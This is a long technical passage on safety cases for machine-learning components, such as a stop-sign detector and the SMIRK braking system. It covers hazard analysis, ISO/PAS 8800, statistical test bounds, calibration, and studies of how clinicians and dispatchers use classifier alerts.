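Assumption B is harder to check, and the misses from separate scenarios add up. If ten scenarios could each cause 1 missed sign in 10,000, the vehicle would miss 10 in 10,000, five times its budget, even though each scenario looked acceptable by itself. GSN has no rule for adding numbers across branches, so the engineers should keep a table of each scenario's share beside Claim 3 and check that the total stays within the budget.

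The engineers should also be able to trace the argument in both directions. Every scenario under UCA-1 should lead to evidence or to a recorded decision to accept the risk, and every test should trace back to a scenario. A mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90, for example, does not trace back to any particular scenario, so the engineers could delete it without weakening the argument.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

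Carmakers have an international specification for this kind of argument, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers AI in mass-produced vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. It sets no pass mark for models. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) quotes the specification's reason, that nobody can write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk for every AI system. Developers instead have to build an argument for their own project, ending in a claim for "the absence of unreasonable risk".

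Abbaspour and colleagues note that developers following the specification start on the argument before they collect data or train a model. This order is sensible because Evidence 4 requires recordings of whole approaches to half-covered signs, and a team that had collected only single images would have to send its cars out again.

The specification's chapter on arguments covers their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Much of the evidence comes from work the specification already requires. Hawkins goes through these requirements phase by phase.

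| Phase | Evidence the developers produce | In the stop-sign branch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A definition of the possible inputs, the safety requirements, and known weaknesses with the inputs that trigger them | R1 and the survey of signs |
| Design | The architecture, the development process and the component itself | The route from the camera to the decision component |
| Data | Requirements on the dataset, a safety analysis of it, and records of how the team built and checked it | The labelling instruction and the audit |
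| Verification | Results showing that the system meets its requirements, and reasons for confidence that it does nothing unintended | The 299 recorded approaches |

The specification requires each safety requirement on the AI to trace to a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. Requirements on the dataset must trace to the safety requirements. R1 satisfies the first rule because it comes from a loss scenario, and the labelling instruction satisfies the second because it traces to R1. If the detector meets R1 only in clear weather, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team can then keep the vehicle off the road in fog or add another source of information about signs.

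Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to others, in this case vehicle-level standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, although an annex works through an example of STPA. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The criticism is fair and also applies to the stop-sign vehicle. A carmaker could produce every document in the table and still have no good reason for choosing 99% in R1, because that reason has to come from the hazard analysis and the risk budget.

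### Other ways to build the argument

Gleirscher and Carlan designed their pattern for teams that use several kinds of hazard analysis. One module divides the argument into component failures, which engineers find with FMEA, and dangerous events for the whole system, which they find with fault trees or STPA. A module for each method then follows that method's reasoning from events to causes. In the last module, engineers argue that they have identified the right requirements for a countermeasure, implemented them and verified them.

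This would suit a vehicle whose camera can break and whose detector can miss signs even when working normally. The engineers could use FMEA for dead pixels and STPA for half-covered signs, then combine both in one argument. The pattern goes further than Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's because it requires evidence of implementation and verification. But a team would still need AMLAS to argue about training data, because that evidence consists of items such as design changes and test results.

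Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the pattern on 18 master's students in six groups. Four groups could use it directly to build an argument from their own analyses. This suggests that people can learn the pattern quickly, but it doesn't show that their arguments were sound. The published example, another train door, uses only FMEA and fault trees, so it doesn't demonstrate the STPA module.

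Size is a problem for all these patterns. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani found 13 UCAs for their door controller, which led to dozens of scenarios and dozens of diagrams. The stop-sign vehicle has six UCAs and 24 outline scenarios for its brake command alone. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) argues that AMLAS has a similar problem because engineers have to fill in its templates by hand, which may not be practical for a vehicle with many learned components.

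Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), automated part of the work in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*. They store the system design, the STPA results and the safety case in one computer model. Their program follows the links from losses to hazards, commands, UCAs, scenarios and countermeasures, creating the matching GSN elements. If one countermeasure deals with several scenarios, the program links to it instead of copying it.

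Ahlbrecht and colleagues also made two changes to Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's pattern. They added a level for commands, which makes it obvious when engineers have forgotten to analyse one. For the stop-sign vehicle, an empty space under "release the brakes" would show that nobody had considered how the vehicle could pull away into a cyclist's path. They then linked each assumption to a justification, usually a task such as a peer review of the UCA list, and recorded whether the task had been completed. GSN arguments usually leave assumptions unsupported, but this change is an improvement because the stop-sign branch is weakest at its unsupported assumptions.

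They demonstrated the program on a system that warns pilots about possible collisions. They deliberately left the example incomplete, and the program's checks found the gaps. Engineers had accepted justifications for 12 assumptions but had carried out only eight of those justifications. One remaining task was to review whether they had found all the scenarios in which the system fails to warn a pilot about another aircraft.

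The checks can detect an empty list but not an incomplete one. If the list of signs included permanent ones but left out those held by road workers, the checks would still pass, because every box would be filled in and every link intact. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation can create a false sense of confidence. Their approach still seems worth using for any system with more than a few dozen scenarios, if people use the time it saves to review the content.

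*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the literature on safety cases instead of a hazard analysis. It reviews 112 studies and classifies their claims, arguments and evidence. The seven kinds of evidence include test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from real use. The paper also provides templates and four patterns for recurring problems, such as frequent updates or having no correct answer to compare a system's output with.

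This material is mainly for generative AI, whose abilities developers may discover only after training. Much of it is unnecessary for a stop-sign detector, which has a fixed task and gives answers that a person can usually check. The pattern for updates is relevant because developers will retrain the detector. The list of evidence types can also help a team that has thought only of test scores to consider other evidence. But the team still needs STPA to identify problems such as leaves hiding signs in summer, which a classification of evidence does not reveal.

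The BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded, is the broadest of the alternatives. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places AMLAS beneath an argument about the whole system, which in turn sits beneath an ethical argument. The ethical argument's central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. The vehicle in the earlier example, which reduced total harm but increased harm to pedestrians and cyclists by half, would fail this claim. It would also fail Claim 1 in the stop-sign branch, which refers to any group of road users. The BIG argument would also require the developers to show that no group bears risk from the vehicle without benefiting from it.

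Habli and colleagues illustrate the system argument with a satellite that detects wildfires. It must identify 95% of the active fires it observes and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The detection requirement avoids the weakness in SR1 by counting fires instead of frames, so a satellite could not satisfy it with many good images of the same few fires.

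Black squares on their diagrams, called assurance claim points, link to separate arguments about confidence. In one of these arguments, the team explains how it generated and reviewed its list of hazardous scenarios. The stop-sign team could use an assurance claim point for Assumption B to keep the details of the STPA workshops out of the main diagram.

The system argument also covers safety outside the operating domain, which the stop-sign branch does not. Claim 1 applies only on city streets at up to 50 km/h. If snow covers every sign on a street, or a diversion sends the vehicle onto a faster road, the branch gives no reason to think the vehicle will behave safely. The developers therefore need another claim, with its own loss scenarios and tests, that the vehicle recognises when it is leaving its operating domain and can come to a safe stop.

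## Gathering evidence about the model beyond its accuracy

Evidence 4 in the stop-sign branch is a direct count of failures, with no misses in 299 approaches to half-covered signs. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that such counts are rarely enough by themselves, because no team can test more than a small part of what a vehicle will encounter.

Burton describes a failure as the end of a chain of causes. A limitation in the training data or the model's design leaves the model with a weakness. Certain inputs expose the weakness and cause an error, which becomes a failure if the rest of the system does not compensate for it. Burton's four categories of evidence cover different parts of this chain.

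| Category | What the evidence measures | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often the system fails on a sample of inputs | Missed signs per 10,000 approaches |
| Weaknesses of the model | Which errors occur, and what triggers them | Whether misses come in runs or cluster behind leaves |
| Measures during operation | The share of errors that other parts of the system catch | Missed signs that the map supplies |
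| Measures during design | Whether choices about data, model and operating domain reduce the errors | A corrected labelling instruction |

The categories depend on one another. For example, a corrected labelling instruction is weak evidence until a measurement shows that the retrained model finds more half-covered signs. Burton also notes that the running system may be unable to catch some kinds of missed object, so the design has to do more to prevent those misses. A team can use the framework to notice that it has neglected a whole category, but Burton presents no measurements and gives no rule for how much evidence is enough. Statistical methods can partly determine how much is needed.

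### What a test without failures can prove

The calculation behind the 299 approaches works for any number of independent trials. If a detector finds *n* signs without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate *p* is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 signs without a miss. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 47,000 signs for the same bound.

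A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the bound still passes one test in 20. If a team builds ten versions that each miss 1% of half-covered signs, and tests each version on a fresh set of 299 such signs, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A reviewer cannot take the other attempts into account if the safety case mentions only the version that passed, so the evidence should include the number of attempts.

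Combining bounds also lowers the confidence that they all hold. The stop-sign branch needs one bound for half-covered signs and another for all other signs. If each has 95% confidence, the team can guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. To guarantee 95%, it needs 97.5% for each, which lengthens the run of half-covered signs from 299 to 368 and the run of other signs from almost 30,000 to about 36,500.

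These calculations assume independent trials, but frames of the same sign are not independent. At 50 km/h the camera takes about 43 useful images of each sign, so 30,000 frames come from only about 700 signs. If the detector finds every sign, the upper bound on its miss rate per sign is 3 ÷ 700, or 43 in 10,000. A car parked in front of a single sign would collect 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but those frames would provide almost no evidence about how the detector handles other signs.

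What counts as a separate trial depends on the loss scenario. If leaves hide the sign, each trial needs a different sign behind a different plant. If glare is the problem, a second drive past the same sign in different light can count as a new trial. If the problem is an unfamiliar design, a thousand signs of that design count as only one trial.

### Data coverage and label quality

The classifier might miss a sign because the training images include too few half-covered signs, or because annotators left those signs unlabelled. To address these two loss scenarios, the team counts the images for each condition in the operating domain and rechecks a sample of the labels. The team could still overlook a gap in the data, because the counts cover only the conditions it listed.

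Evidence 3 in the stop-sign branch is an audit of randomly chosen labels, which can find badly drawn boxes but not signs that have no box. To find those, the auditors need to sample whole images and look for signs themselves.

Label errors also limit what a test can measure. If 1% of the labels in a test set of 30,000 signs are wrong, there are 300 label errors, while a detector that just meets a limit of one missed sign in 10,000 misses only three. People therefore have to check every case where the detector and the label disagree. This check will not find signs that both the annotator and the detector missed, so the team should also compare the recordings with an independent source, such as the council's list of sign locations.

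Successive video frames are almost identical, so a team that divides frames at random between training and testing will test the model on near copies of its training images, which can make the test too easy. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which describes a pedestrian-braking system, avoided this during training by keeping all the frames from each video sequence together.

### Weighting each condition by how often it occurs

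A test set rarely has the same mixture of conditions as the road. An operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use, lets the team combine separate results into one rate:

overall failure rate = sum over input regions of (frequency of region × failure rate in region)

Here is an invented example for the stop-sign detector:

| Region | Share of all signs | Miss rate in the region | Misses per 10,000 signs overall |
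|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view by day | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Clear view at night | 19% | 5 in 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Half covered | 1% | 2 in 100 | 2.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.18 |

Only 1% of the signs are half-covered, but these account for 92% of the misses and push the detector over its budget of 2 misses in 10,000. Halving the miss rate for half-covered signs would reduce the overall miss rate to 1.18 in 10,000, while halving it for all clear signs would reduce the overall rate only to 2.09.

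The miss rate depends on the profile as much as on the model. In a test set with equal numbers of signs from each region, the same detector would miss 67 signs in 10,000, about 30 times its rate on the road.

Burton cautions that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any overall failure rate is an approximation. The team should calculate the rate for several plausible distributions and use the highest in the argument. After deployment, it should check the distribution it used against data from the fleet.

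### Results by subgroup and condition

In some loss scenarios, the classifier's misses all involve one group of people or one kind of weather. To look for these scenarios, the team reports results separately for each subgroup and condition.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a way to do this when some conditions have very little data. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate tally of successes and failures for each. They tried the method on YOLOv12, an object detector, using a public set of driving images. These are some of the results for detecting people:

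| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), where *n* is the number of people in the images for that situation. It is 1 with no data and shrinks as data accumulate. The estimate starts from a neutral assumption of 50%, so its formula is (found + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 6/24 for fog. A pessimistic or optimistic starting assumption moves the fog estimate to 22% or 28% but hardly changes the one for clear days. For trucks in fog at night, the data contained a single truck, which the detector missed. The plain success rate is therefore 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The CUBICS result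 is a fairer summary of one observation, as long as the 33% is reported with its uncertainty.

If it is uncertain which situation the vehicle is in, CUBICS splits the evidence between the possible situations. With an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the tally for rain and 0.2 to the tally for dry weather. Herd and colleagues then combine the estimates for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs. The combined estimate for people is 65.3%, the same as the pooled estimate, but it has 21 times the uncertainty because it includes uncertainty about the rare situations and about how rare they are.

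The fog result also shows a weakness of the operational profile. The detector was more than twice as likely to miss a person in fog at dawn or dusk as on a clear day, but only 22 of the 24,650 people were in these conditions, and they account for 0.2% of the misses. Detecting all 22 would barely change the overall failure rate. A low overall rate therefore cannot replace a limit for each condition, so the acceptance criterion for the stop-sign vehicle applies to each type of junction scenario and each group of road users.

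Herd and colleagues count each person as an independent trial, although several people in one foggy image may share the same fate. They also count a distant, mostly hidden pedestrian the same as a nearby one, so the 35% miss rate is not a rate of dangerous misses. They acknowledge several other limits:

- The number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three settings each would make 59,049, most of them with little or no data.
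- Old results never lose weight, so the estimates can become out of date if the detector's performance changes.
- If the vehicle mistakes clear weather for fog, easy successes inflate the estimate for fog, especially when there are few real observations.
- A situation that nobody anticipated has no tally at all.

Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 subgroups and a 5% significance level, an average of one will look unusually bad by chance. The team should collect new data for any subgroup that looks bad before concluding that the detector has a problem there, and restrict the detector's use in the meantime if the possible harm is serious.

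### Robustness to realistic change

Raindrops on the lens, sensor noise or slightly dimmer light may make the detector miss a sign it would otherwise find. To test for this, the team alters test images in controlled ways or films the same sign in different conditions. It then has to compare results sign by sign, because a detector that finds 97 of 100 signs in dry weather and 95 in rain may have lost five signs and gained three others.

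A robust model can also be consistently wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, point out that a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust. They therefore measure robustness against the true label and combine it with the operational profile. Their result is an estimate of the probability that the model will misclassify a random input from real use. They calculate it in four steps:

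1. They divide all possible inputs into cells small enough for everything in a cell to have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that images of different classes usually differ by some minimum amount.
2. They estimate how often real inputs fall into each cell by smoothing a sample of operational data.
3. They test many slightly different inputs from each cell and record the share that the model gets wrong.
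4. They multiply each cell's frequency by its failure rate and add up the results, carrying the uncertainty through to the total.

In a demonstration with points on a square, the model's average failure rate over 62,500 cells was 0.30%, but it rose to 0.49% when each cell was weighted by how often inputs fell in it. The weighted rate was higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

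Dong and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely higher than the estimate. The bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure they list as the variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.88%. Either the figures listed as variances are standard deviations or the bound is too low.

Images have far too many possible cells for this approach, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers to estimate how common it is. They then test small changes around a random sample of existing images. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs.

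For the robot, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model. Adversarial training had lowered the estimated failure probability in their other image experiments, even where it raised the ordinary test error. But it cut the robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a drop that a team reporting only robustness would miss. They warn that such a large loss can make a detector less reliable overall.

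The method has significant limits for a stop-sign detector. It covers only classification, and Dong and colleagues leave location, detection timing and tracking to future work. It does not address errors such as assigning a sign to a side road or detecting it half a second late. It also assumes that inputs are independent and that the dataset reflects real use, although developers often deliberately balance their datasets.

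A more serious problem is that, in cells without labelled data, Dong and colleagues take the majority of the model's own predictions as the correct label, so a detector that consistently missed one kind of sign could appear nearly perfect there. The version for images avoids this by testing only small alterations of existing images, but it leaves out whatever the dataset lacks. A branch over half a sign, for example, changes far more of the image than these alterations do. The method is better suited to checking the model on familiar inputs than to finding new ways it can fail.

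### Calibration of scores

A vehicle might slow gently for a possible sign with a score of 0.6 and brake firmly at 0.9. If the scores don't match how often the detector is correct, the decision component receives misleading feedback and may respond too weakly or too strongly. To check calibration, the team groups the detector's boxes by score and calculates the share in each group that are correct. About 80% of boxes scored around 0.8 should contain a sign.

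Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.8. Of the 900 around apparently clear signs, 756 are correct, and of the 100 around apparently half-covered signs, 44 are correct. In total, 800 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, which matches the score, but a box around an apparently half-covered sign has only a 44% chance of containing a real sign.

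This check also covers only the boxes the detector draws. A sign without a box has no score to check, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss many signs.

The same applies to temperature scaling, which Burton lists as a remedy for poor calibration. It divides the model's raw output by a constant before converting it to a score. With a constant of 2, a half-covered sign's score of 0.4 becomes 0.45. The new scores may match real frequencies better, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector still misses the same signs. If a person reads the scores, the team also needs trials with users, because people may respond badly even to well-calibrated scores.

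### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can give a confident answer about an object unlike anything in its training data. It may ignore an unusual temporary sign or mistake a red balloon for a stop sign. To test for this, the team leaves some kinds of object out of the training data and checks how the system handles them. The team can also add an out-of-distribution monitor, which rejects inputs that appear unlike the training data.

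The results cover only the unfamiliar objects that the team thought of. They also depend on what happens after a rejection. If the monitor checks only objects that the classifier has detected, it can prevent false alarms but cannot recover a missed sign. It can also reject real signs.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how much difference such a monitor can make. In this 2022 project, Swedish researchers and engineers built a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator and published its code, data and safety case. They limited the operating domain to a rural road on a clear day, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

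SMIRK's radar looks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A detector called YOLOv5 then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a final check rules out physically impossible results. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks, so the monitor can prevent braking but cannot start it.

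The SMIRK team set requirements for the detector and had engineers who had not developed the model test it on separate images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
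| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the requirement on false positives. With the monitor, it passes all four requirements as tested but fails the last as written. It comfortably meets the requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians within 50 centimetres. But the team took the 93% figure from an example in AMLAS and checked it in the simulator, rather than deriving it from a risk budget like the one for missed stop signs. Meeting that figure therefore doesn't show that it is strict enough.

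The data rules required images of pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and seen from every angle. The team roughly matched the age and gender mix to that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, but included more women to reduce possible bias.

These images came from only eight simulated people. Three appeared in the development data, two in the internal tests and three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) in the final verification. The final set has 208,884 images but provides only three trials of how the classifier handles people who look different from those in training. Success in all three would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

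The monitor is an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the verification images. Within 80 metres, it reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or about nine additional misses for each false positive removed.

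The results by subset show who the additional misses were. These counts cover all distances:

| Subset | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74 | 87 |
| Men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Pedestrians at the edge of the image | 165 | 226 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The results for men are more worrying. Because of how the team divided the data, the "men" subset contains only the construction worker, whom the monitor apparently classed as unfamiliar. The safety case's log of known errors covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the construction worker.

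All of the additional misses happened between 10 and 50 metres, where braking matters most. There were none within 10 metres because the team had switched the monitor off at that range, where it was unreliable. The consequences in use could be worse than expected from the image counts, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later frame.

Some additional misses may be acceptable because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake for a pedestrian but can do little if the system brakes suddenly for no reason. That reasoning would not apply to a driverless car. Even with a driver, the safety case should explain why a construction worker gets so much less protection than a businesswoman.

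The SMIRK team also tested the whole system, reducing 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that covered every pair of settings. SMIRK braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector correctly recognised the pedestrian, but too late for the car to slow much before hitting them. SMIRK also correctly ignored simple shapes in 13 further scenarios.

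If the 25 scenarios were a random sample and the car braked in all of them, the upper bound on its rate of failing to brake would be 11%. For the four scenarios with the construction worker, the bound would be 53%. The team chose the scenarios to cover pairs of settings rather than at random, so these bounds are only a rough guide.

The paper concludes that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's small operating domain, but the team warns against using the system in a real vehicle. The team did not study how the argument would carry over to real roads or to a car with other driver-assistance systems. The simulated scenes contained only objects the team had added, so the detector had few chances to mistake something else for a pedestrian. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the safety case does not cover someone who has fallen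 in the road.

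## Testing how people act on the classifier's output

SMIRK can miss some pedestrians and still be safe only if the driver is still watching the road. The claim that a human checks the output is a claim about behaviour, and it needs evidence just as a claim about sensitivity does. Few teams gather that evidence. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a University of York safety programme and found that only one had used a method for studying the wider system of work that the technology would join.

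Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the patients who have a disease, and a doctor working alone recognises 80% of them. A developer might multiply the two miss rates and claim that together they miss only 2%. But the doctor makes the final decision, so the share of sick patients missed is:

P(flag) × P(doctor dismisses the flag) + P(no flag) × P(doctor misses the disease without a flag)

The 2% figure assumes that the doctor accepts every correct flag and is as accurate as usual on patients who aren't flagged. If the doctor instead dismisses 5% of correct flags and, reassured by the lack of a flag, misses 80% of the other sick patients, the total share of sick patients missed is 4.5% + 8% = 12.5%. That is better than the doctor alone, but worse than acting on every flag without a doctor.

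Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe a dilemma for doctors who use the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for sepsis. The system adds little if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, but if they accept its advice blindly, they are not checking it. This dilemma is too stark, since a flag can usefully make a doctor look again at one patient in fifty. But the paper's conclusion still holds that nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the clinician is now part of the system. A doctor's check could work when the doctor has information that the model lacks. In the paper's example, the software may recommend more fluid because the electronic record is incomplete, while the doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

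### The person as a controller

STPA treats the person who checks a classifier's output as another controller. This person has limited time and feedback, and their process model includes their opinion of the classifier. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output with too little checking, including when they relax because it has raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people disregard advice that deserves attention.

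For example, an emergency dispatcher might use software that analyses calls for signs of cardiac arrest. One unsafe control action (UCA) is "Dispatcher does not give resuscitation instructions while the caller is beside a person in cardiac arrest". Thomas's four classes of scenario, extended slightly to cover instructions that have no effect, lead to quite different causes.

| Class | Possible cause |
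|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | An alert is on the screen, but the dispatcher ignores it because most earlier alerts were false |
| Unsafe feedback | The caller reports normal breathing, and the software gives no alert |
| Unsafe control path | The dispatcher gives instructions, but the caller does not understand the language |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The caller understands but cannot move the patient into position |

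An analyst who wrote "human error" for every entry in the table would probably recommend more training, which would help mainly with ignored alerts. Even for those, training may not help much if dispatchers never learn which alerts were right, because they can't correct their opinion of the software without that information. A requirement to tell them the outcome of each alert would address this.

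### An STPA of computer-aided diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to analyse how a clinician works with software that diagnoses disease from medical images. To concentrate on this interaction, it leaves out poor data, faults in the algorithm and the imaging equipment.

The three controllers in their control structure are the clinician, the diagnostic system and a module inside it that explains its diagnoses. They examined five control actions: the system provides a diagnosis, the module provides an explanation, and the clinician requests clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision.

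The diagnosis and the explanation are feedback, since the clinician is free to ignore them, but treating them as commands causes few problems here. A bigger limitation is that the diagram shows the patient and the treatment only as background, so the analysis leaves out any command that reaches the patient, such as ordering a biopsy.

The hazards name causes, a fault they share with some in the sepsis-alarm study. One hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the clinician must not do so. Nobody can test this constraint without knowing how much reliance is too much. "A patient with melanoma goes home without a biopsy" would be a better hazard, and either automation bias or algorithm aversion could cause it. Hagiwara and colleagues also list clinicians' loss of trust in the system as a loss, although losing trust in an unreliable classifier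 protects patients.

The team found 12 unsafe control actions (UCAs). The system may give a wrong or misleading diagnosis (UCA-2) or an unclear explanation (UCA-8). The clinician may fail to review the output properly (UCA-10), rely on it without considering alternatives (UCA-11) or disregard it (UCA-12). The team then traced causes and identified 22 loss scenarios in four areas: limits of the algorithm, shortages of computing resources, gaps in the interface and clinicians' trust. In one scenario, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it does not fit the way they think about the case. The team prioritized the interface and trust, and wrote six guidelines.

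| Guideline | UCAs addressed | Feature in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| G1: Make explanations clear | 7, 8, 9 | Explanation panels and a written summary |
| G2: Show the system's status and reliability | 2, 3, 4 | Status indicators and a confidence score |
| G3: Let clinicians ask for more explanation | 5, 6 | Buttons and queries |
| G4: Encourage the right amount of trust | 10, 11, 12 | Reminders to verify and prompts to reflect |
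| G5: Keep explanations consistent and point out conflicts | 8 | A score for agreement between explanations |
| G6: Limit mental workload | 6, 10 | A simple layout that includes patient details |

Linking each feature to a UCA is good practice, partly because it lets a reviewer find gaps, such as the lack of a guideline addressing UCA-1. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but they also assert that their scenarios cover every relevant failure of interaction, which goes too far.

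The features can also conflict with one another. Reminders to verify add to the workload that G6 is meant to limit. A large language model writes the summary, and Hagiwara and colleagues warn that clinicians may rely on it without looking at the explanations underneath. The researchers have built a prototype but have not yet tried it with clinicians.

### Whether disagreement between explanations predicts error

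They did test the agreement score. They classified 40 images of moles and melanomas with AlexNet, an image model from 2012, and compared methods of explaining its answers.

Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, produce heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced the model. Hagiwara and colleagues converted each map into marked and unmarked areas, then divided the area that both maps marked by the area that either marked. The mean overlap was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other methods, TCAV and SHAP, score how much different concepts contributed to the diagnosis. The mean similarity between their scores was 0.70, where 1 means both methods gave the concepts the same relative weights, but for some images the similarity was below 0.5.

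Hagiwara and colleagues propose that the interface warn the clinician when agreement is 0.4 or less, which they count as low. But the mean overlap was 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so at least four in five images must fall below that limit. A warning that appears this often does not help clinicians decide which diagnoses to doubt, and they would probably learn to ignore it.

An overlap of 0.13 may not reflect anything about the diagnosis. Grad-CAM tends to mark broad patches, while integrated gradients tends to mark scattered points, so the two can overlap very little even when both mark the same mole. Two unrelated maps that each marked a random 23% of an image would also overlap by about 0.13. Hagiwara and colleagues do not report how much of each image the maps marked.

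In the paper's example, the model labels an unusual but benign mole as melanoma with high confidence. Its explanations for this image agree unusually well, with an overlap of 0.363, nearly three times the average. The paper nevertheless treats this overlap as low enough to prompt a second look.

Hagiwara and colleagues did not check whether diagnoses with low agreement between explanations were wrong more often, and a single image cannot settle the question. They found that many images with low agreement were visually ambiguous, but they do not report inspecting images with high agreement. They acknowledge that explanations can agree when the diagnosis is wrong and disagree when it is right. Their claim that disagreement is "a meaningful indicator of potential safety risks" is therefore still a hypothesis.

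Testing the agreement score would take two studies. The first would compare the model's error rates at high and low agreement, and check whether the agreement score helps predict errors better than the confidence score alone. It would need far more than 40 images, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time would make only about four errors on that many. The second would give clinicians the same cases with and without the agreement score, and count both the model errors they catch and the correct model diagnoses they reject.

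### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this second kind, with emergency dispatchers handling real calls in Copenhagen. Once a second, the software estimated how likely it was that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest, and it flagged the call if the estimate passed a threshold. The researchers randomly chose about half of the flagged calls and suppressed the alert. On the rest, the software showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen.

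By itself, the classifier found more arrests than the dispatchers did. These figures cover 169,049 calls, 1,110 of which were about confirmed arrests.

| | Classifier | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Showing the alerts changed very little. None of the differences below is statistically significant.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
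|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The trial leaves open the possibility that the alerts helped. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better.

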